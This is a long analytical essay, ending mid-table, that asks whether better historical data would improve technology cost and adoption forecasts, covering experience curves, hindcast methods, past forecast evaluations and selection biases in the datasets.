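# Does more and better historical data improve technology trend forecasts?

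## What is a technology trend forecast, and what would better data be?

Many technologies have become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. To make a technology trend forecast, someone estimates that rate from past records and assumes costs will keep falling about as fast. It isn't obvious that more or better historical data would make these forecasts more accurate.

Solar panels are the standard example. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a watt of photovoltaic capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82. The price of modules (the panels themselves, without installation) has dropped by about 10% a year since 1980. If that trend continues from 2013, a watt will cost roughly 15 cents in 2030.

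The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that the average change over the past three decades is a good guide to the next two, and that whatever drove costs down (bigger factories, more efficient panels, cheaper materials) will keep doing so at the same combined pace. It also assumes that a watt of module will remain the same kind of product. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic who asks, "How do we know that the historical trend will continue?" Other energy sources give some reason for doubt. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and electricity from American nuclear plants has become two or three times more expensive. Solar module costs also strayed far from their trend line in the early 2000s.

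### Two laws of falling cost

A performance curve shows one technology's cost or capability, either by year or by the total amount produced so far. Forecasters mostly use inflation-adjusted cost per unit because they can compare it across very different products. Two simple rules describe how that cost tends to fall.

The first descends from Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its generalised form, Moore's law is a rule about cost in any technology:

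p = p₀ · exp(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t the number of years and μ the drift, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Take a product that costs $100 and falls by 10% a year, so μ is about −0.105. It costs $90 after one year, $81 after two, $35 after ten and $12 after twenty. The annual fall in dollars shrinks from $10 in the first year to $1.35 in the twentieth, even though it is always 10%.

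On an ordinary chart, this record soon gets so close to the bottom axis that a 10% fall is hard to tell from a 5% one. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so the step from $100 to $50 is as long as the step from $2 to $1. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log p = log p₀ + μt, a straight line with slope μ. A steady percentage decline therefore looks straight, and a change of pace shows up as a bend. Forecasters measure their errors on the same scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half the true cost.

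Wright's law, or the experience curve, ties cost to production instead of the calendar. The engineer Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. Unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total ever made, doubles:

log p = a + ω · log x

where x is cumulative production, a is a constant and ω is the slope. Suppose that a unit costs $100 when a factory has made 1,000 of them, and that cost falls 20% per doubling. The unit costs $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000, and ω is about −0.32. Each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before, so this line is straight only on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

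The usual figure for solar modules is also about 20% per doubling. Our World in Data's explainer *Learning curves* gives a price of $106 a watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 a watt in 2019, when it had installed 578,553 megawatts. That is nearly 21 doublings. The explainer derives a rate of 19.3% from these numbers, but it mistakenly uses a percentage change where the formula needs an exponent. The correct calculation gives a fall of about 24% per doubling. A difference of a few percentage points matters over so many doublings, since at 20% the 2019 price would have been about $1 a watt.

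The two laws can describe the same history. If cumulative production grows at a steady logarithmic rate r, then μ = ωr, and costs that follow one law follow the other too. The two $100 products above would have identical cost records if cumulative production doubled about every 2.1 years. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that production often grows this steadily, which is largely why the two laws perform about equally well in tests.

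However, a forecaster using Moore's law needs only a date, while one using Wright's law must also forecast future production. Lafond and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their tests by assuming that future production was known. If production causes costs to fall, forecasters can use Wright's law to answer questions that they can't answer with Moore's law, such as what would happen to the price if a government doubled its purchases.

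### Fitting the past and predicting the future

In 1945 the economist Milton Friedman analysed data on alloys for turbine blades. His regression related the time until an alloy failed to stress, temperature and composition, and it did well on every statistical measure. He used it to recommend two new alloys, each of which it predicted would survive several hundred hours at high temperature. A laboratory at MIT tested them, and both ruptured in less than four hours. Armstrong (2001) retells the story in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* and collects a good deal of evidence that Friedman's experience was common.

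Fitting means choosing the constants in a rule, such as μ or ω, so that it passes close to the data. A good fit is weak evidence of good forecasts because the forecaster has already seen those data. With enough adjustable constants, a formula will fit one-off events, such as a strike or a jump in material prices, as readily as the trend. Series that drift over time can also match one another for no reason. Armstrong cites two researchers who took random 25-year series from American historical statistics, regressed them on a few other random series, and could usually "explain" more than half of the variation. In a comparison of 13 forecasting methods on 1,001 series, the ranking by fit had a correlation of 0.49 with the ranking by accuracy one period ahead, and 0.2 with the ranking six periods ahead.

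In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested economist William Nordhaus's rule that technology costs fall with both time and cumulative production. The rule fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later years, and they removed it from their main comparison.

A fairer test is a hindcast, in which the forecaster uses only the data up to a past date and compares the forecast with what followed. With a 20-year cost record, the forecaster can start at the end of year 6, estimate the drift from the five yearly changes so far (the estimation window), and forecast years 7 to 20. The forecaster then moves to year 7, drops the oldest change, adds the newest, and forecasts again. Farmer and Lafond use this procedure, and repeating it through year 19 yields 105 forecasts. Each is out of sample, because the years being forecast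 played no part in the estimate. But the forecasts are far from 105 independent tests, because they reuse the same years, and one price shock in year 12 will spoil dozens of them.

A hindcast also differs from a true forecast because the person who runs it knows how things turned out, and that knowledge can influence the choice of rule or of technologies. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, left out 13 of their 66 technologies because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement, which nobody could have known in year 6. A forecast published before the event avoids this problem, but it takes 20 years to check a 20-year forecast.

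Critics of the M-Competition, the contest among forecasting methods that supplied those 1,001 series, objected that the events had already happened when the contestants "forecast" them. The organiser, Spyros Makridakis, then ran a second contest in real time and found similar results. Armstrong takes this as support for testing methods on withheld data when the method is mechanical extrapolation. That seems right, though the first contest's annual forecasts reached only six years ahead, and technology forecasts often run to twenty.

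### Point forecasts, distributions and calibration

A point forecast is a single number, such as 15 cents a watt for solar modules in 2030, and it is almost certain to be wrong by some amount. A distributional forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that the price of solar modules in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price. Their formula implies a 95% range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar a watt. Anyone about to spend money based on the 15-cent forecast would want to know how wide that range is.

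A single outcome can rarely prove a distributional forecast wrong, so checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals. If only 60 outcomes in 100 do, the forecaster was overconfident; if all 100 do, the intervals were probably too wide. A forecaster who gave every technology the same broad range, taken from their combined history, could be well calibrated on average but not very useful. Statisticians therefore also look for sharpness, which means narrow intervals. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes scoring rules that assess calibration and sharpness together.

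A forecast can improve because its central number lands closer to the outcome or because the probabilities around that number become more trustworthy, and the second can happen without the first. Farmer and Lafond remark that using many technologies did not affect their point forecast for solar at all, but it allowed them to test the error bars.

### Five things that better data can mean

"More and better data" can mean at least five things, and each would reduce forecast errors in a different way, if at all.

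The most obvious kind of better data is a longer record of the same technology. Many of Farmer and Lafond's series have only 15 or 20 points. One unusual year distorts the average more in a short record than in a long one. A 30% jump moves the average of five yearly changes by about six percentage points, and the average of thirty by about one. But older years help only if the technology is still improving at roughly the same rate.

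Cleaner measurement, which doesn't require more years of data, means that the numbers describe the same thing throughout. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in any decade, but televisions and transistors change. Some series record what producers spent and others what buyers paid. A change of source can also look like a change in trend, and even the solar record changes sources. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three, and its figures from 2010 onward rest on benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe.

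Better data can also mean extra variables, such as production, research spending or patents. Wright's law is the simplest case, because it adds only one. An extra variable may hold information that the cost record lacks, but the forecaster may have to predict it too. If a rule keeps its old constants and adds a new one, the forecaster must also estimate them all from the same short series.

Records of more technologies also help forecasters judge how often a 30-year trend breaks down. Fifty histories give some idea, whereas the history of solar modules alone is only one trend. Using the histories together, which is called pooling, depends on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that all technologies follow the same kind of process and differ only in its parameters, such as the rate of improvement.

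Finally, data can be more recent, since even a long record may be out of date. The series in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), which come from Farmer and Lafond, end in 2013 at the latest. The chemical series end decades earlier because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Updating the series would give forecasters a current starting point and show whether the old rates held.

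A new database usually changes several of these at once, so if forecast errors then fall, it is hard to tell which change reduced them.

### The claim for more data

The people who argue for collecting more data are largely the same people who ran the hindcasts. In October 2025, the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School (2025) announced a Programme on Forecasting Technological Change. François Lafond and J. Doyne Farmer lead it with Max Roser, who wrote the Our World in Data explainer on learning curves. They want to know which technologies are likely to advance, which might develop so fast that they endanger people, and how quickly new ones will spread. They will focus on the energy transition and artificial intelligence.

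The Oxford Martin School says that technological innovation drives prosperity and social change, but that "we still lack the data and tools to understand it properly". It states without qualification that the programme's work of collecting and analysing data on how technologies change "will improve forecasts". Our World in Data is to host the resulting public resource, and the University of Oxford's advertisement for a *Post Doctoral Research Associate in the Economics of Technological Change* (2025) describes the work as "building a global database on technological progress". *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), an early product of the programme by Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, assembles records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, to forecast how widely a technology will spread.

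There is a serious case that better data would improve forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tested their methods on data series they found through a literature search. The units were inconsistent and the series mixed costs with prices, but they could still predict the size of their forecast errors reasonably well. They regarded this result as a lower bound on what is possible. They wrote that consistent units would very likely improve the forecasts, and they saw considerable room for further gains from more historical data and from data on production, research and patents. Nagy and colleagues also thought that measurement errors in their data were probably adding to their forecast errors.

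The strongest version of the claim is that forecast errors have two sources. Some of the error comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and no historical data can remove it. The rest comes from what forecasters do not know about the past: the true rate of improvement, exactly what the old numbers measured, and how large surprises usually are. Forecasters have worked with short, patchy and dated records, so the second part should still be large, and better records should shrink it. If that is right, adding any of the five kinds of data should bring hindcasts closer to the outcomes or make their stated probabilities more reliable.

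## Why did earlier technology forecasts fail?

Technology forecasts have failed for several reasons, and better data would address only some of them. Sometimes the historical records were poor, and a new technology may have no record at all. But forecasters can also ignore a good record, or assume that something will stay the same when it is about to change. An event such as an oil embargo can upset a sensible forecast. Other predictions are too vague to check.

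Researchers have checked more than a thousand old predictions to see how many came true. They rarely recorded why the others failed, so explanations have to come from the details of each case.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate the forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains the scale, which ran from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Cheap high-capacity communication and business computers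 were rated among the most accurate forecasts, and human hibernation among the least.

Under this rule, a forecast would fail even if seven judges rated it "Okay" and the eighth rated it "Not Yet", because the average would be 2.125. Still, Kahn and Wiener had set themselves a high standard. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such estimates, and they put 25 other innovations on a separate "less likely" list, at odds of up to five to one in favour. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 a better than 83% chance. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list of very likely innovations.

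Some of the trouble came from vague wording, which better historical data would not have fixed. The judges mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean many different things.

The results also varied by field. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that this was because sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing were already obvious in 1967. If so, the forecasters did best where they had good trends to follow, which is an argument for collecting data on more trends.

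The economist John Kay read the list differently. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) wrote that anyone who had projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Only electronics advanced faster than projected. So there were trends to extend outside computing too, but extending them gave the wrong answer. A longer record up to 1967 would have made Kahn and Wiener more confident but no more accurate. Kay adds that automated grocery stores had become feasible but people didn't want them, which a record of technical progress would not have shown either. Nobody has matched the 100 forecasts to actual trend lines, so it is hard to say how many misses each explanation covers. Probably neither is needed to explain the failed forecast of human hibernation, since it had no trend to extend.

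### How scoring rules change the score

In 2012, Carie Mullins and her team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense, carried out the largest exercise of this kind. They took 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They excluded 187 at the start, many of them too vague or incomplete to assess, so the success rates don't cover the vaguest forecasts.

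Mullins also co-wrote *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested nine attributes of a forecast. Only method and horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for those beyond that. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

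In this scoring, a forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrived in 1995, the forecast counted as a miss, just as if the technology had never arrived. The comparison of methods also has a weakness, because nobody assigned methods to questions at random. Forecasters can use a quantitative method only where someone has recorded the relevant quantities, and those quantities may be easier to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the experts would have done better with more numbers.

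Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, then commissioned a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, which dated from 1964 to 2000 and covered subjects from population to space technology. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. The table gives the results for every method with more than ten forecasts.

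| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

This is weaker evidence for trend data than it looks, because each method's forecasts came from only a few documents. A single 1964 RAND Corporation study contained 60 of the 61 expert forecasts. Among the reports that used quantitative trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* was right in 19 of its 28 forecasts, and a United Nations report on agriculture was right in 2 of its 10. Differences in how careful a few authors were could explain much of the gap between methods.

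Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, even after a few extreme misses were removed, while an uninformed guess would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins nevertheless concluded that every method did better than a guess. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. The 58 expert forecasts provided no such evidence, but that doesn't show that the experts did better than a guess. Forecast horizon made no significant difference this time, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 37% beyond twenty. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast can miss by only three.

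The rule also treats every forecast as a claim about a date. In 1978, forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have registered jobs in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the forecast counted as a failure because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, slightly too early under the rule. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives this example among others and advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, which Open Philanthropy funded.

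Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive result. They took 81 predictions about military equipment in 2020 from five sources, mostly from the 1990s and including a novel, and asked ten senior Army technologists to rate how fully each had come true. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a tested working system, or had one on sale or in experimental use. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

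That is a long way from 14%, but the scoring explains some of the difference. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because it came before their window opened in 2012. The military score also left out failures to predict a technology at all, which may be the more dangerous mistake for an army. As in the 1967 list, predictions about information technology did better (0.87) than those about weapons, vehicles and armour (0.65).

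Strict grading can also lower forecasters' scores. Luu's *Futurist predictions* gives the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7%, although he relies heavily on extending exponential trends. A trend line may give the speed of a future computer, but forecasters still have to guess how people will use it.

### Ascher and outdated assumptions

In his 1978 book *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners*, the political scientist William Ascher compared past forecasts of population, energy, transport and other subjects with what happened. He argued that a forecast's accuracy depends much less on its method than on its core assumptions, the forecaster's basic beliefs about how the future will differ from the present. If those are wrong, a sophisticated model just works out their consequences in more detail. Ascher called the habit of keeping an assumption after evidence has contradicted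 it "assumption drag".

Fye and colleagues found that method was one of only two factors that mattered in their data, which seems to contradict Ascher. But method and assumptions are hard to separate. Someone who extends a trend takes the rate of change from recent figures, while an expert may rely on a rate that was right ten years ago. Quantitative methods may do well partly because they update the core assumption. None of these studies recorded what each forecaster had assumed or how old the assumption was, so none of them tests Ascher's claim directly.

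Kahn and Wiener's list comes closest to a test. They made all 100 forecasts at the same time, yet accuracy ranged from about 80% in computing to less than half in the other fields. Ascher would expect this if their belief in rapid progress was right for computing and wrong elsewhere. But that belief was not outdated in 1967. If Kay is right, progress in the other fields slowed afterwards, and no one could have established that in advance, even with the latest data.

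Older predictions also loosely fit his argument. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were coming true. Specialists were no better than anyone else at predicting their own field, which might be expected if they shared the assumptions of their time.

Some assumptions prove wrong because of events whose timing nobody could have predicted. American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980 often failed to allow for surprises such as the efficiency gains after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, according to a review cited by New Space Economy. A forecaster in 1965 couldn't have known when an embargo would come, but could have given a wider range by looking at how often energy trends had broken before. Historical data might therefore have improved the stated uncertainty without changing the central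 forecast.

### Solar power and a trend in plain view

Solar power is the clearest case of forecasters making too little use of the data they had. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes scenarios for the world's energy system every year. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, its main scenarios showed solar growth slowing soon after publication, even though the long fall in module prices was public knowledge. Installations kept exceeding those scenarios. The problem persists and is not limited to one agency. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper from October 2025, cites recent findings that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

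The agency's defence is that its scenarios are not forecasts. A scenario describes what would happen if governments kept to certain policies, often ones they have already adopted or announced. If a government then introduces a new solar subsidy, that condition no longer holds, so a different outcome does not make the scenario wrong. This is a fair reply to some of the criticism. If Wright's law is right, the defence also applies to part of the error in costs, because panels would have become cheaper more slowly if the world had made fewer of them.

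The defence is a weaker answer to people who used the scenarios for planning. Governments kept strengthening their support for solar power, but the scenarios assumed they would stop, which pushed the numbers in the same direction each time. Anyone who treated the main scenario as a forecast needed to correct for that. Even modellers who try to make realistic projections often get them wrong, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*.

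Experts may disregard a public trend for fear of ridicule. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. But he also warns that prices may hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material, became expensive.

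Hindsight also makes the right data look more obvious than they were. The National Academies remark that useful data were available before Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, but people can usually find such data once they know what to look for. A forecaster in 1990 who doubted that solar power would keep getting cheaper could have pointed to nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

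### Experts against simple models

If experts were making too little use of the trend, simple models that follow it should have beaten them. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, using six energy technologies for which they had both observed costs and expert elicitations. In these structured surveys, specialists estimate future costs and how uncertain those estimates are. The researchers also made forecasts from various past years with Moore's law and Wright's law, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

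Overall, the models forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual costs more often, and their central forecasts were closer. But for almost all the technologies, costs fell further than either the experts or the models had forecast. Neglecting the trend can therefore explain only part of the experts' error, because models that followed the trend also forecast costs that were too high. When Meng and colleagues looked ahead to 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though expert forecasts for 2019 had been less accurate.

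The comparison has a single end year, and the technologies are related. Laura Díaz Anadón, a co-author, makes this point in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a co-author's institute. Cheap finance or a boom in Chinese manufacturing could have lowered several of the costs at once, so the six results may include only two or three independent surprises.

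In a repeat survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, wind specialists were more optimistic than in an earlier round, partly because costs had fallen in the previous five years. Revising their views was sensible, but it also means their earlier cost forecasts had been too high.

People sometimes forecast better than a trend projection. In *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared crowd forecasts with projections from historical data on the first 16 questions about measurable trends on Foretell, its forecasting site. The crowd's mean error was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on only half of the questions, which suggests that its advantage came from avoiding a few large misses. People can know about a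 new law or a pandemic before it shows up in the data.

### Technologies without a record

Forecasters of human-level artificial intelligence had no historical data on it to extrapolate from. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range, which discarded most of what predictors had said about their uncertainty.

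Predicted dates for human-level AI were often 50 years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Only 15 predictions had already failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, so they were mainly measuring disagreement. Predictions that far apart can't all be right, but the spread doesn't show which are wrong. In a separate review of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser adds that predictors meant different things by "AI", and that about 70% of the forecasts in a later collection came from three groups of people. The review also lists a page by the research group AI Impacts about an error in the 2012 paper, so that paper's finer comparisons need some caution.

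Lack of data was part of the problem here. The forecasters got almost no feedback, because nobody had yet built the machine whose arrival they were predicting. But some of them had excellent data on the growth of computing power, and predicted that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if no new ideas are needed. People can estimate fairly well how long steady engineering work will take, but not when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. More data on computer speeds would not have helped forecasters work out how many insights were missing.

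New energy technologies pose a milder version of the problem, because they have a cost but too little production to fit an experience curve. For *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) instead asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, which experts can judge better than future costs. They then gave the new technology the range of learning rates seen in older technologies of the same type. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The check covered only three technologies, and the researchers could already see their histories.

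## What do the historical databases contain and leave out?

Most of the cost hindcasts draw on one collection of records, and about two thirds of its technologies are chemicals. Newer collections cover more kinds of technology but mostly track usage rather than cost. All of these collections contain few failures, so hindcasts based on them are a better guide to established technologies than to new ones that may never catch on.

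### The Santa Fe database

Béla Nagy and colleagues built the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute. Their 2013 tests used 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of annual records. They chose technologies based on what data was available. They searched research articles, government reports and market research, and included any product that was measured in the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of figures for both production and cost (or price).

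Most of the 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond collected also come from this database. The table shows all 66 by sector, and the 53 of these that they kept for their tests. Metals such as aluminium count as chemicals here.

| Sector | Collected | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 39 | 4 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 2 |
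| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 53 | 13 |

The many chemical records from the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book end before the 1973 oil embargo, which would have been an obvious test of whether prices of plastics and other oil-based products could keep falling.

Nagy and colleagues hoped that with many independent records, any biases would be random and largely cancel out. That is reasonable for measurement errors, but it works less well for dozens of chemicals whose records come from the same book and the same boom years. Some of these chemicals are also ingredients of others. For example, manufacturers make styrene from benzene and polystyrene from styrene, and all three have their own entries.

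Long records also carry far more weight than short ones, because the number of possible hindcasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Judging by the lengths of their records, 1,270 of these, or one in five, were about American milk, which has a 79-year record. Milk, primary aluminium, primary magnesium, transistors and computer memory chips together account for almost half. Only nine of the 53 technologies have records long enough for even one forecast 20 years ahead.

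Farmer and Lafond found that their results stay qualitatively the same when every technology has equal weight. This addresses the dominance of milk, but not the small number of technologies at long horizons. The milk record is also an odd one to rely on, because it measures performance rather than cost. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, point this out about both milk and cars, and add that excluding the two would not change their main results much.

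The database rarely covers the start of a technology's life, but applying Wright's law requires cumulative production from the first unit onwards. Lafond and colleagues filled the gap by assuming that production had always grown at its average recorded rate, so that earlier production equals the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. For a factory that made 1,000 units that year, the estimate of earlier production is 10,000 units if output grew by 10% a year and 100,000 if it grew by 1%.

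For a slow-growing product, the estimate can therefore be much larger than the recorded production. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, so cumulative production barely rises over the record, and the fitted curve implies that "cost" falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production. For solar modules, whose production grew quickly, the same method gives a fall of 23%.

### How Farmer and Lafond chose 53 technologies

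Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they estimated the drift for each of the 66 and tested whether it was below zero. They kept a technology if, given how much its yearly changes varied, a drift that low would occur less than 10% of the time without a real trend.

Thirteen technologies failed the filter. Six were in energy: nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, gas turbine power, onshore gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. The others were refined cane sugar, American corn, gas cookers and four chemicals. The filter removed more than half of the energy technologies but fewer than a tenth of the chemicals, so a collection already weighted toward chemicals became more so.

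Some of the 13 were getting cheaper, but unsteadily. Brazilian ethanol and geothermal electricity both fell in cost by about 5% a year over roughly 25 years. Geothermal passed the test, but ethanol failed because its price swung about ten times as much from year to year. The length and period of a record also affected the result. The database has two records for magnesium, and the 40-year one passed while the 19-year one showed no trend and failed.

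The main problem is that the test used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts then "predicted". This can make trends look more persistent than they are.

Suppose 100 technologies each start at a cost of $100. In each of the next two decades, a coin toss decides whether a technology's cost halves or doubles at a steady pace. On average, 25 technologies will follow each of the four possible paths. At year 10, a forecaster extends each technology's trend from the first decade.

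| First decade | Second decade | Cost at year 10 | Forecast for year 20 | Actual cost at year 20 | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Halves | $50 | $25 | $25 | Yes |
| Halves | Doubles | $50 | $25 | $100 | No |
| Doubles | Halves | $200 | $400 | $100 | No |
| Doubles | Doubles | $200 | $400 | $400 | No |

Half of the 100 forecasts are right and the other half are wrong by a factor of four, because the first decade holds no information about the second. If we keep only the technologies whose cost fell over the full 20 years, 25 remain. Their costs halved in both decades, so every forecast is exactly right and the trend looks dependable, even though the changes were random.

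Forecasters can reasonably consider only technologies that have been improving, as long as they judge improvement from data from before the forecast period. A filter that used only the first decade would have kept 50 technologies, and the hindcast would have correctly shown that half of the forecasts failed.

The real filter is much less severe. A technology can have several bad years and still pass, as solar modules did despite departing from their trend in the early 2000s. The 13 technologies that failed were not necessarily hard to forecast. Nagy and colleagues did not apply this filter, and refined cane sugar was among the technologies they forecast best. Even forecasts for nuclear power might have been reasonably accurate, since a forecaster who extended its rising costs would have predicted further rises. By contrast, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite, expert forecasts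 of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Farmer and Lafond argue that their basic results don't depend on which technologies they include. In an appendix, they removed about half of the 53 technologies at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that errors grew with the horizon in the same way. This shows that no small group of technologies drives the result, but it doesn't test the filter, because every random half comes from technologies that had already passed it. Putting the 13 excluded technologies back and running the hindcasts on all 66 would test the filter directly, but Farmer and Lafond don't report doing that. The filter may have made little difference, but their published checks can't establish that.

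### Technologies that never got a long record

Tests on the 66 technologies in the database can't correct for the ones that never entered it. Products that stay expensive often aren't sold long enough to have ten years of prices. The database also includes only products whose falling costs someone found interesting enough to plot. Lafond and colleagues point out that it comes from experience curves that other researchers had published, so it isn't a representative sample of technologies.

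Requiring production data narrows the selection further. Lafond and colleagues cut the 53 technologies to 51, dropping DNA sequencing because it had no production figures and electric cookers because production hadn't grown, which made it impossible to estimate how many had been made before the record began. Nagy and colleagues mention that annual production rarely falls much in their data. The database therefore provides little evidence about what happens to costs when an industry shrinks.

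How much the omission of failed technologies matters depends on the forecast. Solar modules in 2013 had decades of sales behind them, so other established products were a fair comparison. For a technology that has only just reached the market, the forecaster also needs to know how often such technologies stall or disappear, and a database that includes only survivors will make this seem rarer than it is.

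### Records of adoption

Adoption databases record how much of a technology people used, such as kilometres of railway or the share of homes with a dishwasher. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800. *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (Nemet, Greene and colleagues, 2023) provides yearly figures for countries and for the world. HATCH now covers more than 200 technologies, from farming to digital devices.

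These databases can include technologies that spread without getting cheaper, which Farmer and Lafond's filter would have removed. But Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* that HATCH still favours technologies that reached the market, because it relies on public adoption data. Coverage also varies by country. Of the 130 technologies with national records that they used, 42 had data for only one country, while the United States had data for 120.

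Greene and colleagues fitted a symmetrical S-curve to each of 5,990 national records. They kept the 1,750 for which the curve explained at least 95% of the variation and growth was positive but not implausibly fast. (The methods section of their manuscript gives slightly different counts, but the share is similar.) This filter makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare how fast technologies spread. Using the remaining records to test whether S-curves predict adoption would be circular, because the filter has already removed the poor fits.

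Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues did want to test forecasts, and they selected their 120 mature technologies differently. Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), describes the selection in detail. The starting collection had 1,362 records of 339 technologies, many from HATCH and CHAT. Wagenvoort first cut off any period of lasting decline, then applied the rules in the table.

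| Rule | Technologies removed | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 data points | 49 | 290 |
| Adoption has passed 80% of its estimated ceiling | 74 | 216 |
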